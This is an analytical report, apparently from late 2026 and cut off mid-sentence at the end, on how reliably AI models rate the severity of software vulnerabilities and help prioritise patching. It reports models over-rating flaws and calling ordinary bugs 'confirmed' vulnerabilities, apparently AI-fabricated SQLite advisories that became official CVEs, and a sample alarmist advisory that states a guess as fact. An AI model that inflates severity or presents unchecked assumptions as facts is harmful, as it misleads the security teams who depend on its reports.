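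Both figures may overstate how often an independent analyst would agree with the model. *About this dashboard* (2026), the glossary for Anthropic's public figures, defines the model's severity as the one recorded on the report before any external review. Neither the glossary nor the May post mentions hiding that rating from reviewers. A reviewer who sees "High" on a well-argued report with a working attack may choose High more readily than one who hasn't seen the model's rating. Anthropic could measure this effect by removing the rating from a random half of the reports.

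### What a review of high ratings leaves out

The May result covers only findings that the model rated High or Critical, so it could reveal over-rating but not under-rating. Even a review of all 6,202 would not have shown whether the model rated any of the other 16,817 too low.

If 2% of those 16,817 were High or Critical, the model would have under-rated about 336 serious flaws. At 5%, it would have under-rated about 840. Anthropic estimated that the higher-rated findings contained nearly 3,900 serious flaws, so 336 would be about 8% of all serious flaws in the two groups. The lower-rated group is almost three times as large as the higher-rated one, so even a low error rate would mean many under-rated flaws. Estimating that rate requires reviewing a sample of the low ratings.

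At maintainers' request, Anthropic had by then sent 1,129 findings without first reviewing them. The model had rated 175 of these High or Critical and the other 954 lower. The maintainers' verdicts on those 954 could have shown how often the model rates severity too low, but Anthropic's post gives no breakdown of them.

### The disclosure dashboard

Anthropic also opened a public dashboard in May to track its findings. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, reported that it showed 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed to 281 projects at the time. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026).

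| Stage | Findings, 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates from all Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Nearly two thirds of the reports therefore reached maintainers with no rating but the model's own.

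The dashboard's ledger has room for three severity ratings per finding, from the model, the outside firm and the maintainer. Anthropic can't publish details of an unpatched flaw, so it first publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the finding's details. Any later change to the details would produce a different code. The hash covers the model's rating and the firm's, if there is one yet, so outsiders can eventually check that nobody has changed those ratings.

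Anthropic tabulates agreement only between the model and the firms, for 1,868 findings. The rows below give Claude's rating and the columns the firm's.

| Claude's rating | Firm: Critical | Firm: High | Firm: Medium | Firm: Low | Same level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 56% |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 96% |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 91% |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 79% |

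Exact agreement was 88.0%, almost the same as in April, and kappa works out to 0.78. Claude rated severity higher than the firms did in 169 cases and lower in 56. Its Critical ratings were the least reliable, since the firms lowered 132 of the 302.

The table seems to contradict the May result. The firms kept 96% of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated High or Critical at one of those levels, compared with 68.9% of the real ones in May. The model may have improved, but the selection of findings could also explain the difference. The table covers findings in the ledger, and their number almost matches the 1,862 that Anthropic reported after a firm's review. Anthropic gives priority to reporting High and Critical flaws, so a finding that a firm lowered to Medium is more likely to be among the roughly 4,000 that the firms have judged real but Anthropic has not yet reported.

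Suppose Claude rates 1,000 real flaws High, and the firms confirm that rating for 700 and lower it for 300. If Anthropic has so far reported 350 of the 700 but only 15 of the 300, a table of reported flaws would show 96% agreement (350 out of 365), even though the true rate is 70%.

The same selection would make under-rating look more common than it is, because flaws that a firm raises to High move up the reporting queue ahead of those it confirms as Low. Of the 438 findings that Claude had rated Medium or Low, the firms raised 38 (8.7%) to High or Critical. Applying that rate to the 16,817 lower-rated findings from May would give about 1,460 serious flaws, which is probably far too many. Still, the 38 cases show that Claude does under-rate serious flaws, including three that it rated Low and the firms rated Critical.

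The headline rate of 94.2% also needs careful interpretation because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions how the rate could rise from 90.8% at launch while the ledger grew to include more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Duplicates can be real flaws, so the higher rate is compatible with these counts. But it does not measure how many new vulnerabilities the model has found. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many reports duplicated its own.

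Garrity points out in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger gives severity levels without the CVSS metrics behind them. The missing metrics also make the over-rating harder to diagnose. A reader can see that Claude chose Critical and the firm chose High, but not whether they disagreed about the privileges an attacker needs or the damage an attack could do. The two may also have used different scoring methods.

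### Maintainers are harder to convince

Anthropic's table doesn't include the maintainer's rating, but the software supply chain company Echo compared ratings for 27 of the findings that had received CVEs. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports the results.

| Severity level | Mythos Preview | Maintainers and independent CVSS scoring |
|---|---|---|
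| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Only 13 of the 27 ratings (48%) matched. The model had over-rated 13 flaws and under-rated one, in the data-processing tool jq. Of its eight Critical ratings, one matched. The 48% figure is rough because the sample is small and covers only flaws that were public early on, but it is far below the 88% agreement with the outside firms.

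In one of these cases, the model rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO as Critical, an outside firm lowered it to High, and MinIO settled on Medium. An attacker needs a root credential for the cluster to exploit the flaw, and even then can only read data.

The model also rated a flaw in Temporal Server as Critical because an attacker could control other users' tasks. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 (Low). The attacker must already control an area of the system that holds a privileged internal credential, and can affect only tasks they know about.

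Both downgrades depend on what access an attacker needs beforehand, a kind of judgement models also often got wrong when scoring CVE descriptions. Reading the source code evidently did not solve the problem. Anthropic says on the dashboard that maintainers often apply their own severity rules, which Claude cannot see when it rates a flaw. Maintainers' interest in low ratings may also contribute to the downgrades. When ratings differ, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer.

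### What curl's maintainers found

The fullest account by a maintainer comes from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. His *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes the first check. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl and sent the project a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, which it rated Low. Three of the others described behaviour that curl already documents, and the last was an ordinary bug.

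The model was much better at finding bugs than at deciding which ones were vulnerabilities. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false alarms.

A second, larger check covered 45 claimed vulnerabilities in curl from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. This free service, launched in October, uses Mythos and other Claude models to scan open-source projects and sends the findings to their maintainers, according to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026). Curl signed up and received its findings on 5 November, with one rated Medium and 44 rated Low. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the project's verdicts.

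| Curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, severity Low | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 findings identified something worth fixing. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year.

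Curl's standards account for some of this. The project had recently decided to stop treating far-fetched problems as Low vulnerabilities, and it assigns its own severity levels because its developers don't believe in CVSS. Another project might have accepted more of the 45.

The results also show that agreement "within one level" can be a weak measure of accuracy. If an ordinary bug counts as None, curl lowered the Medium finding to Low and 40 of the Low findings to None. All 45 ratings were then within one level of curl's, but only four matched. Anthropic's severity scale has no None level, so its agreement table leaves out mistakes of this kind.

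Curl's review is also one of the few in which people checked every low rating a model gave, and they found none of the 44 too low. But a sample that small is consistent with an under-rating rate of up to about 7%. Serious flaws are rare in code that people have checked as thoroughly as curl's, so the model probably had few to under-rate.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that some security experts also argued that the May scan's result reflected curl's robustness more than the model's limits. That is a reasonable explanation for finding only one vulnerability, but a weaker excuse for calling five findings confirmed.

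A model cannot rate a flaw it never finds, so an empty report is also weak evidence of safety. In late August, Stenberg wrote that neither Anthropic's Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that within days, a system from the security company AISLE found flaws that led to six CVEs. AISLE competes with OpenAI and Anthropic and chose which success to publicise.

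### Outside tests of the model's judgement

XBOW, which sells automated attack testing, had ten of its experts try Mythos Preview. In *Mythos for Offensive Security*, Ziegler (2026) praises the model's ability to find flaws but calls its judgement mixed. The model tended to overstate the practical relevance of what it found. When checking whether a suspected flaw was real, it rejected false alarms better than many earlier models, but it sometimes also rejected real flaws because the evidence did not formally meet its criteria.

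XBOW's explanation is that the model takes instructions too literally. In one test, models had to decide whether a script was safe to run against a customer's website. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the older Claude Opus 4.6, and it often misjudged scripts that broke the purpose of a rule but not its wording. The test didn't cover severity ratings, but it suggests that a team should write out its severity rules in full instead of expecting the model to infer them.

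XBOW also found that the model did worse without access to the running website than without access to the source code, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. XBOW's business is testing live websites, so it has an interest in this result, but the result is consistent with what happened with Temporal and MinIO. A flaw's severity depends in large part on how people run the software.

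Tenable, another security company, tested the model for more than 500 hours. It reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs with the same prompt. Tenable doesn't explain how it calculated this figure, which covers both the number of findings and their rankings, so it can't be read as the share of flaws whose rating changed. Still, the variation means that agreement measured on one run may not hold for the next.

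The most favourable outside assessment is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of public evidence by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI was unsure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws than earlier models, because spending on the search had risen at the same time. It concluded that the clearer gains were fewer false alarms and better assessment of severity. The evidence on severity is thin, because the review gives no figures comparing models' severity ratings and relies partly on reports from companies such as Cloudflare that Mythos could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. That ability should help a model recognise when a flaw is worse than it looks, but it could also encourage the kind of over-rating seen with bug bounty reports.

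### The critics and the replies

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had found thousands of High and Critical vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the company had extrapolated this figure from 198 reviews. Carlini and colleagues had acknowledged that they could not be certain, and that their estimate would hold only if reviewers agreed with the model's ratings as often on the remaining findings.

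It did not hold, at least for the High and Critical findings that reviewers had checked by May. Even so, "thousands" was a fair estimate if the unchecked findings resembled the checked ones, since 62.4% of 6,202 is about 3,870. The April post's estimate of more than a thousand Critical flaws looks weaker. The outside firms upheld only 56% of the Critical ratings in the dashboard's table, and one in eight held up in Echo's comparison.

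The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that so few of the flaws had patches and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. He also wrote that Mythos was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One reader fairly objected that nobody could know that without the missing data.

Anthropic says that publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers and that maintainers are overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The hashes partly meet the demand for openness, since readers can use them to detect any later change to the details. They don't show how Anthropic chose which findings to send for review, and that choice has the greatest effect on the agreement figures.

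Patch counts are a poor test of severity ratings because a maintainer may fix a trivial bug in minutes but need months to fix a dangerous one. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, but this is also a poor test because it is more relevant to risk than to severity.

### Newer models

The dashboard pools every Claude model, so it cannot show whether Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.2 rates flaws better than Mythos Preview did. Mythos 5 has been available since August in Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). For each finding, the product gives a severity and separately states how confident the model is that the flaw is real, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. This separation is useful because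 the reviews in May found many more real flaws with inflated ratings than flaws that did not exist.

OpenAI has reported a reduction in over-rated findings, but that does not measure agreement with outside reviewers or show how often findings are under-rated. Curl's November review is more recent than any of the figures for Mythos Preview alone, but Stenberg did not know which Claude model had produced the 45 findings.

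## Deciding which flaws to fix first

A severity rating is only one input when a security team reads an advisory and decides whether to drop other work to patch a flaw. The team has to answer five questions, and this order wastes the least effort:

1. Is the flaw real?
2. Does the organisation run the affected software, and can an attacker reach the faulty part?
3. Are attackers exploiting the flaw, or likely to start soon?
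4. What would a successful attack harm?
5. How soon must someone act?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is "no", the flaw needs no further work unless something changes. A CVSS base score provides only part of the answer to the fourth question.

### Is the flaw real?

In July 2026 a new GitHub repository published 55 advisories, many about SQLite, a database engine used in most phones and web browsers. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, an investigation for the security company JFrog, Berger (2026) concluded that 54 of the advisories were fabricated, apparently by AI. The other described a real bug, but nobody had verified the details in its CVE record.

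Berger closely examined six of the SQLite advisories, which had scores from 7.5 to 9.8. One attributed the flaw to a function that SQLite's developers added in mid-2025, long after the version named in the advisory. Another pointed to lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file that has 2,706 lines. A third described a fix in version 3.51.3, but the relevant file had not changed in that version. Berger also ran the attack commands from each advisory, and none crashed SQLite.

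The missing code shows that the flaws don't exist, whoever wrote the advisories. The evidence that an AI wrote them is weaker, since it comes partly from GPTZero, a tool that estimates whether text is machine-written.

These records became official because nobody had to reproduce the flaw first. Anyone can request a CVE and propose a CVSS score through a public form run by MITRE, the non-profit that operates the CVE programme. Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE and most other bodies that assign CVEs for other people's code rely on reporters to be honest. They often lack the money or equipment to check a claim themselves. SQLite's creator, Hipp (2026), says in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE never contacted the developers.

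The NVD then listed some of the flaws as Critical, and CISA also rated them Critical in its additions to the records. Red Hat scored one of them 10.0 and lowered it a day later to 7.6, still a High rating, although the flaw did not exist. *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the Dutch national cyber security centre also passed on a warning. MITRE rejected the whole batch on 31 July.

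The scorers may have applied CVSS correctly, since a flaw like the ones described could well deserve 9.8. A language model that scored the same text perfectly would have given the same score. Agreement among several official scores also wasn't evidence that the flaws were real, because the scorers had probably all relied on the same advisory.

A model can help with this first question if it can read more than the advisory. Hipp reports that the software company SUSE ran many of the records through Claude, which concluded that they were "fabricated". A model with access to the source code can easily check whether a named function exists in a named version. Berger lists other warning signs, such as no mention on the maintainer's security page, no link to a code change and contradictory version numbers. These are weaker evidence, because a real flaw that nobody has patched yet may have all of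 them.

Skipping the check is riskier when a model also writes the fix. Berger warns that an AI agent given a false CVE may try to patch code that isn't there and make unnecessary changes.

### Is the affected software present and reachable?

To decide which flaws to fix first, most organisations use a scanner that compares a list of installed software with the version numbers in CVE records. A match shows that the faulty code is present, but not that an attacker can use it. Suppose an online shop's software includes an image library with a flaw in the part that reads TIFF files. If the shop accepts only JPEG files and never calls that part, attackers can't reach the flaw, but the scanner still raises an alert.

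Shi et al. (2026) report that a common problem with tools such as GitHub's Dependabot is that their coarse matching can't determine whether a vulnerable component is exploitable, so analysts spend a lot of time reviewing cases one by one. They built a benchmark to test whether AI agents can take over this work, because no existing benchmark covered it.

The task suits an agent that can read the organisation's code and settings. A chatbot that sees only the advisory cannot do it, so a confident "you are not affected" from one deserves no weight. Even with full access to the code, a model may wrongly rule out an attack, much as OpenAI's Codex dismissed 18 of 40 real bugs in Android drivers. A team that accepts a verdict of "unreachable" should record the reason, because the flaw will become reachable if the shop starts accepting TIFF files.

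### Are attackers exploiting it, or likely to?

Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9* found that a flaw in the KEV catalogue is almost certainly a real threat, but that the catalogue holds only 0.5% of published flaws and omits 94% of those with evidence of exploitation. For flaws outside the catalogue, a team needs a forecast of exploitation. EPSS provides one for free, so a language model's forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than EPSS or adds information to it.

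The most direct comparison is Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task*. The company built an agent that gave three models the public records of 50,000 CVEs and asked for the probability that each would be exploited within 30 days. It then calculated how many exploited flaws a team would catch by fixing the 10% with the highest probabilities.

| Ranking | Exploited flaws caught by fixing 10% | Compared with a random 10% |
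|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | about 20% | 2 times as many |
| Claude 3.7 | about 20% | 2 times as many |
| Gemini 2.5 | about 35% | 3.5 times as many |
| EPSS | 80% | 8 times as many |
| Empirical Security's own model | 95% | 9.5 times as many |

With the same number of fixes, a team following EPSS's ranking would fix about four times as many exploited flaws as one following GPT-4o mini's, and more than twice as many as one following Gemini's.

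The models' answers were also hard to use as probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if attackers exploit about 10% of the flaws it rates at 10%, and so on up the scale. The models' answers skewed high and clustered on a few values, and Empirical Security found that estimates from all three were often too high and often too low. But it published no calibration error for them, and Ullah and colleagues note that few studies of models report calibration. Clustered answers also make it hard to rank flaws. If a model gives 3,000 flaws the same probability and the team can fix only 500, the probability doesn't help the team choose which ones.

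The size of the gap may be overstated for several reasons. *Empirical Foundation* mentions that Empirical Security's team worked on the latest version of EPSS, and the company has its own forecasting model to promote. The three language models are old, and two of them were cheap even when new. EPSS also draws on signals that the agent did not supply, so the test partly measured which system had better data. The models' results fell sharply after the first 15% or so of exploited flaws, and the company suspects that this is where public reports of exploitation ran out. If so, the models were recognising attacks that had already been reported, which is useful, rather than forecasting them.

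Empirical Security's argument about cost is weaker, because it assumes that 250,000 CVEs would be rescored every hour. The company extrapolates from the $2,400 it cost to score the 50,000 CVEs with three models to get $288,000 a day. EPSS itself is updated only once a day, and few teams have 250,000 different flaws to rank.

In its April 2026 security guide, Anthropic recommends patching KEV entries first and then using EPSS "to prioritize the rest", as quoted in an O'Reilly article. Although Anthropic sells language models, it does not suggest replacing EPSS with one.

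### How well the forecasts themselves do

EPSS is a demanding baseline but far from perfect. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) says that some EPSS values are known to be inaccurate. In an independent test, *Ties at the Top* (2026), Martinuz and Ceravolo also measured much lower performance than the 80% above. They reconstructed each flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication and removed flaws already in KEV. They then selected the top 5% by each score and counted how many CISA added to KEV over the next 180 days.

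| Flaws published | Number selected | Later KEV entries | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

In 2025, a team using EPSS would have fixed about 120 flaws for each one that later entered KEV, and a team using CVSS about 380. Both would have missed 21 of the 40 flaws that entered KEV. The 2026 numbers are too small to show a reversal. All these EPSS scores came from version 4, which FIRST replaced on 15 June 2026, so the current version may do better.

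CVSS did badly in 2025 partly because so many flaws have the same score. Flaws tied at 9.8 took 1,678 of the 1,919 places, and the researchers had to choose among them by publication date. Other ways of breaking the tie would have caught from 3 to 9 of the 40, still fewer than EPSS. In early 2026 the range was 1 to 5, so which system did better depended on the tie-break. This is another reason to worry about models that over-rate flaws, because moving hundreds of 8.8s up to 9.8 makes the tie larger and leaves more of the selection to the tie-break.

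### Why a forecast may use only what was known on the day

One vulnerability in the study, CVE-2025-68613, had an EPSS probability of 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% at 30 days. CISA added it to KEV in March 2026, almost three months after publication. Anyone who tested EPSS with the 30-day figure but described the result as a first-week forecast would make its early predictions look more accurate than they were. Exploitation produces news stories, attack code and updated advisories, and a system that reads these afterwards can recognize that a vulnerability has been exploited without having to predict it.

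In *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data*, Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues (2017) found that earlier studies had made this mistake by splitting their data at random, which mixed future flaws into the training set. Some had also artificially balanced the numbers of exploited and unexploited flaws, which made a rare event look easy to predict.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage*, tried to measure the effect with a small statistical model that weighs public evidence about each flaw. With a random split and evidence from any date, the model's top 50 contained 4.4% of the flaws that attackers later exploited. With a split by time and only evidence from before the decision date, it contained 0.5%. They call this an 8.5-fold inflation, but the figure is fragile because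 0.5% of at most 457 exploited flaws is only about two. The paper also reports 2.6% for another test that respected the dates, and compared with that result, the inflation would be less than twofold.

Language models make the problem harder, because withholding a news story from the prompt doesn't remove it from what the model learned in training. Telling the model to reason as if it were an earlier date doesn't reliably stop it from using later knowledge. In *ExAnte* (2025), about 87% of answers from GPT-4o and Claude on one set of questions relied on later knowledge when the prompt gave no special guidance. Explicit instructions helped those two models on another set, but hardly helped Gemini. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) found no consistent benefit from prompting. Leakage averaged 40% when the knowledge was one day past the cutoff and 28% when it was 30 days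 past. Neither study used software flaws, but an EPSS-style forecast also covers 30 days.

MITRE has acknowledged inaccurate publication times in 87% of its recent CVE records (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*), so splitting flaws by those times may put some on the wrong side of the cutoff date.

The cleanest test is to have the model forecast which of the flaws published this week will be exploited, store the answers and check them after 30 days. Collecting enough cases takes longer. Martinuz and Ceravolo needed more than nine months of CVEs to get 40 that were later added to KEV.

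### What would it harm, and how soon must someone act?

SSVC was designed for these last two questions. Its tree has four decision points.

| Decision point | What the analyst decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | What evidence of attacks exists | None; Public PoC (attack code is public or the method is well known); Active |
| Automatable | Whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in | No; Yes |
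| Technical Impact | How much control or information the attacker gains | Partial; Total |
| Mission & Wellbeing | How badly an attack would affect the organisation's work and people's health and safety | Low; Medium; High |

The four outcomes differ in who gets involved and how fast:

- **Track**: fix the flaw in the normal update cycle and reassess if new information appears.
- **Track\***: keep to the normal cycle, but watch the flaw closely.
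- **Attend**: involve supervisors and fix the flaw sooner than normal.
- **Act**: involve senior leaders and fix the flaw as soon as possible.

Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw that gives them total control, but they can't automate the attack. In CISA's tree, the outcome is Track if Mission & Wellbeing is Low, Attend if it is Medium and Act if it is High. So the same flaw can wait at one organisation and need emergency work at another. If nobody is exploiting a flaw, the outcome is never Act, however severe the flaw is.

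### Four models on SSVC

*Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad et al., October 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 on 384 vulnerabilities. It used twelve prompting techniques and ran everything three times, for a total of 165,888 queries. The models assessed the four decision points, and ordinary code then applied the decision tree to their answers.

The reference labels for the first three points came from Vulnrichment, a public dataset in which CISA records its SSVC judgements. CISA can't know what a flaw would do to a particular organisation, so the researchers simulated the fourth by telling the models to assume they worked for a country's only power company (High), a supermarket chain (Medium) or a small-town leisure centre (Low).

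The table shows the lowest and highest F1 that each model reached across the twelve techniques.

| Decision point | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.54–0.79 | 0.13–0.63 | 0.51–0.60 | 0.02–0.10 |
| Automatable | 0.56–0.66 | 0.59–0.66 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.10–0.34 |
| Technical Impact | 0.53–0.65 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.44–0.64 |
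| Mission & Wellbeing | 0.32–0.43 | 0.23–0.27 | 0.23–0.26 | 0.23–0.26 |

Worked examples in the prompt helped most on Exploitation, where GPT-4o mini scored 0.16 with instructions alone and 0.63 with examples that showed the reasoning. Examples did not help on Mission & Wellbeing, where Gemini did worse with them.

The next table compares the final outcomes with the reference. A false alarm is an outcome more urgent than the reference, and a miss is a less urgent one.

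| Model | Correct | False alarms | Misses | Unknown or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22,192 (54%) | 7,709 (19%) | 5,113 (12%) | 6,458 (16%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 11,435 (28%) | 18,015 (43%) | 1,868 (5%) | 10,154 (24%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8,901 (21%) | 11,894 (29%) | 1,001 (2%) | 19,676 (47%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7,755 (19%) | 26,590 (64%) | 810 (2%) | 6,317 (15%) |

All four models raised false alarms more often than they missed urgent flaws. Only Gemini got a majority of outcomes right, but it missed more urgent flaws than the other three combined, partly because it chose Track more readily. (The paper's introduction attributes 11,900 false alarms to Gemini, but its detailed results show the figure is DeepSeek's.)

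The reference outcome was Track in 79% of cases, so a program that always answered Track would have beaten every model, including Gemini at 54%, even though it would have missed every emergency. Kappa was only 0.06 to 0.10 in the power company scenario. When the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, only DeepSeek reached the level statisticians conventionally call "fair". DeepSeek's many "unknown" answers are also less damaging than wrong ones, because the researchers invited models to report missing information and a person can take over those cases.

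Much of the over-rating came from unfounded reports of active exploitation. Claude 3 Haiku's answers led to Act in 62% of cases, compared with 2% in the reference. The tree gives Act only to flaws under active exploitation, so the model must have reported it at least that often, usually without grounds. Checking KEV would have caught many of these mistakes.

The type of organisation also had little effect on the models' answers. The tree can't produce Act when Mission & Wellbeing is Low, yet Claude's answers led to Act as often for the leisure centre as for the power company. The share of GPT-4o mini's answers that led to Act stayed between 42% and 44% in all three scenarios. Both models' answers were evidently based on how bad an attack sounds in general, and hardly at all on what it would do to a leisure centre.

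All four models date from 2024 or January 2025, and the researchers left out the more expensive models of the time, so the error rates are a poor guide to how a late-2026 model would perform. The test is easy to repeat on a newer model. If the model's outcomes don't change when the power company is replaced with a leisure centre, it isn't assessing risk.

### Ten experts and two models

*Automating Cyber Risk Assessment With Public LLMs* (Unal and Celiktas, 2026), a study from Işık University in Istanbul, reached a much more favourable result. Ten senior experts and two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, assessed 15 scenarios, each combining a real vulnerability with an organisation. The models' scores correlated with the experts' median at 0.94 to 0.97. The models took under 4 seconds on average per assessment, and the experts took 6 minutes.

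The models did not choose the scores. They read each scenario and picked a condition for each of a fixed list of factors, such as whether a patch exists, and a formula did the rest. The weights in the formula came from a survey in which 101 security professionals ranked 19 factors that affect likelihood and 12 that affect impact. The researchers converted ranks into weights with a standard rule, where M is the number of factors and k is a factor's rank:

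weight = (1/M) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/M)

With 12 factors, the first gets a weight of 0.26 and the last 0.007. An organisation that disagrees with these priorities can adjust the weights without changing the model.

Unlike the SSVC outcomes, these scores changed with the organisation. Three of the scenarios placed the same technical flaw in different settings, such as a small business and critical infrastructure, and the scores changed accordingly. This may be because the fixed list of factors makes the model consider the organisation explicitly, but these scores also came from GPT-4o, which is more capable than the cheaper GPT-4o mini used in the SSVC study.

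The correlations don't rule out a tendency to overstate risk, because a model that scored every scenario two points too high would still have a perfect correlation. Correlations also tend to be high when scenarios range from trivial to disastrous. When the researchers compared only the order of the scenarios, agreement was lower, at 0.85 to 0.93.

The experts agreed very closely with each other. Their reported consistency (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.996) implies an average correlation of about 0.96 between any two of them, so the models agreed with the group about as well as one expert agreed with another. Analysts rating real flaws with CVSS agree far less, so the scenarios were probably clearer than a typical advisory. A model that does well on them may do worse when facts are missing.

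### Do analysts choose better with a model's advice?

None of these comparisons measures whether teams fix the right flaws sooner when they can consult a model. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of analysts the same advisories, showing only one group the model's advice, and comparing their decisions. Ullah and colleagues found no such trial in their review, and no test of whether a model's explanations change analysts' decisions or help them judge when to trust it. One system, POLAR, reportedly improved on manual triage, but it was tested as a replacement for analysts rather than as an adviser to them.

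The review covers work up to September 2026 but may have missed some, because it was done without direct search access to the main research databases. It recommends a study that measures analysts' triage decisions and their trust in the model. The study should include some advice that the researchers know is wrong, because analysts who follow good advice may follow bad advice just as readily.

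## Telling a decision maker how sure the rating is

How sure a model sounds affects whether people follow its bad advice. A model may give a severity score of 9.8 after tracing an attack through the source code, or after guessing from a two-line description. Someone deciding whether to take a server offline needs to know how the model arrived at the score.

### Missing facts, disputed judgements and future events

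Suppose a company's invoice server uses an open-source image library. A flaw in the library lets anyone who supplies a crafted image run code on the server, without an account or help from a user. Nobody has checked where the server gets the images it passes to the library. If they come from the internet, Attack Vector is Network and the flaw scores 9.8. If they come only from files already on the server, Attack Vector is Local and the score is 8.4. This is a missing fact, and an engineer can find it by reading the server's code. (A public database would probably give the library itself 9.8 under FIRST's worst-case rule, but the company is rating the flaw in its own server.)

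A rating can remain uncertain even after everyone has the facts. Suppose the attack works only one time in five. One analyst rates Attack Complexity Low because the attacker can keep trying, and another rates it High because success depends on luck. For a server that accepts images from the internet, Low gives a score of 9.8 and High gives 8.1. More investigation won't resolve the difference, because they disagree about how to apply the standard.

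The most anyone can offer is a probability that attackers will use the flaw next month, because nobody can look up the answer and experts can't settle it by agreeing on a definition.

| Source of doubt | In the example | How to deal with it | What to tell the decision maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Whether the images come from the internet | Check the code | The score in each case, and who can find out |
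| Disputed judgement | Whether an unreliable attack counts as complex | Adopt a house rule | The reading chosen, and the other one if it would change the action |
| Future event | Whether attackers will exploit the flaw | Forecast it | A probability and the period it covers |

A single CVSS score, such as 9.8, doesn't show whether it is based on a confirmed fact or an assumption, or whether the team agreed on it. The score also stays the same whether the chance of exploitation is 0.1% or 60%.

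### One flaw, three advisories

Suppose also that the server has a public upload page, that EPSS gives the flaw a 4% probability of exploitation within 30 days, and that installing the patch takes the server offline for two hours. The next maintenance window is on Sunday, five days away. A model could turn these facts into an alarming message:

> This vulnerability is rated critical (9.8/10). Remote attackers can take complete control of your invoice server without a password. A breach could expose all customer data and cause severe financial and reputational damage. The server should be patched immediately.

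This message presents a guess about the server as a fact. "Could" doesn't indicate how likely a breach is, and the message doesn't mention that patching would interrupt the working day. If the manager accepts that interruption and then learns that the server never took images from the internet, they will take the next warning less seriously. In simulated security work, *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* similarly linked the frequency of high-confidence alerts to both over-reliance and lasting scepticism.

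The same facts also support a reassuring message:

> This flaw affects only programs that pass untrusted images to the library. There are no reports of attacks, and exploitation in the near future is unlikely. The fix can go into the next regular update.

The first two sentences are true, but the message is misleading because a reader will assume that the invoice server is not one of the affected programs, which nobody has checked. The message also omits what an attacker could do.

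A better version starts with the action:

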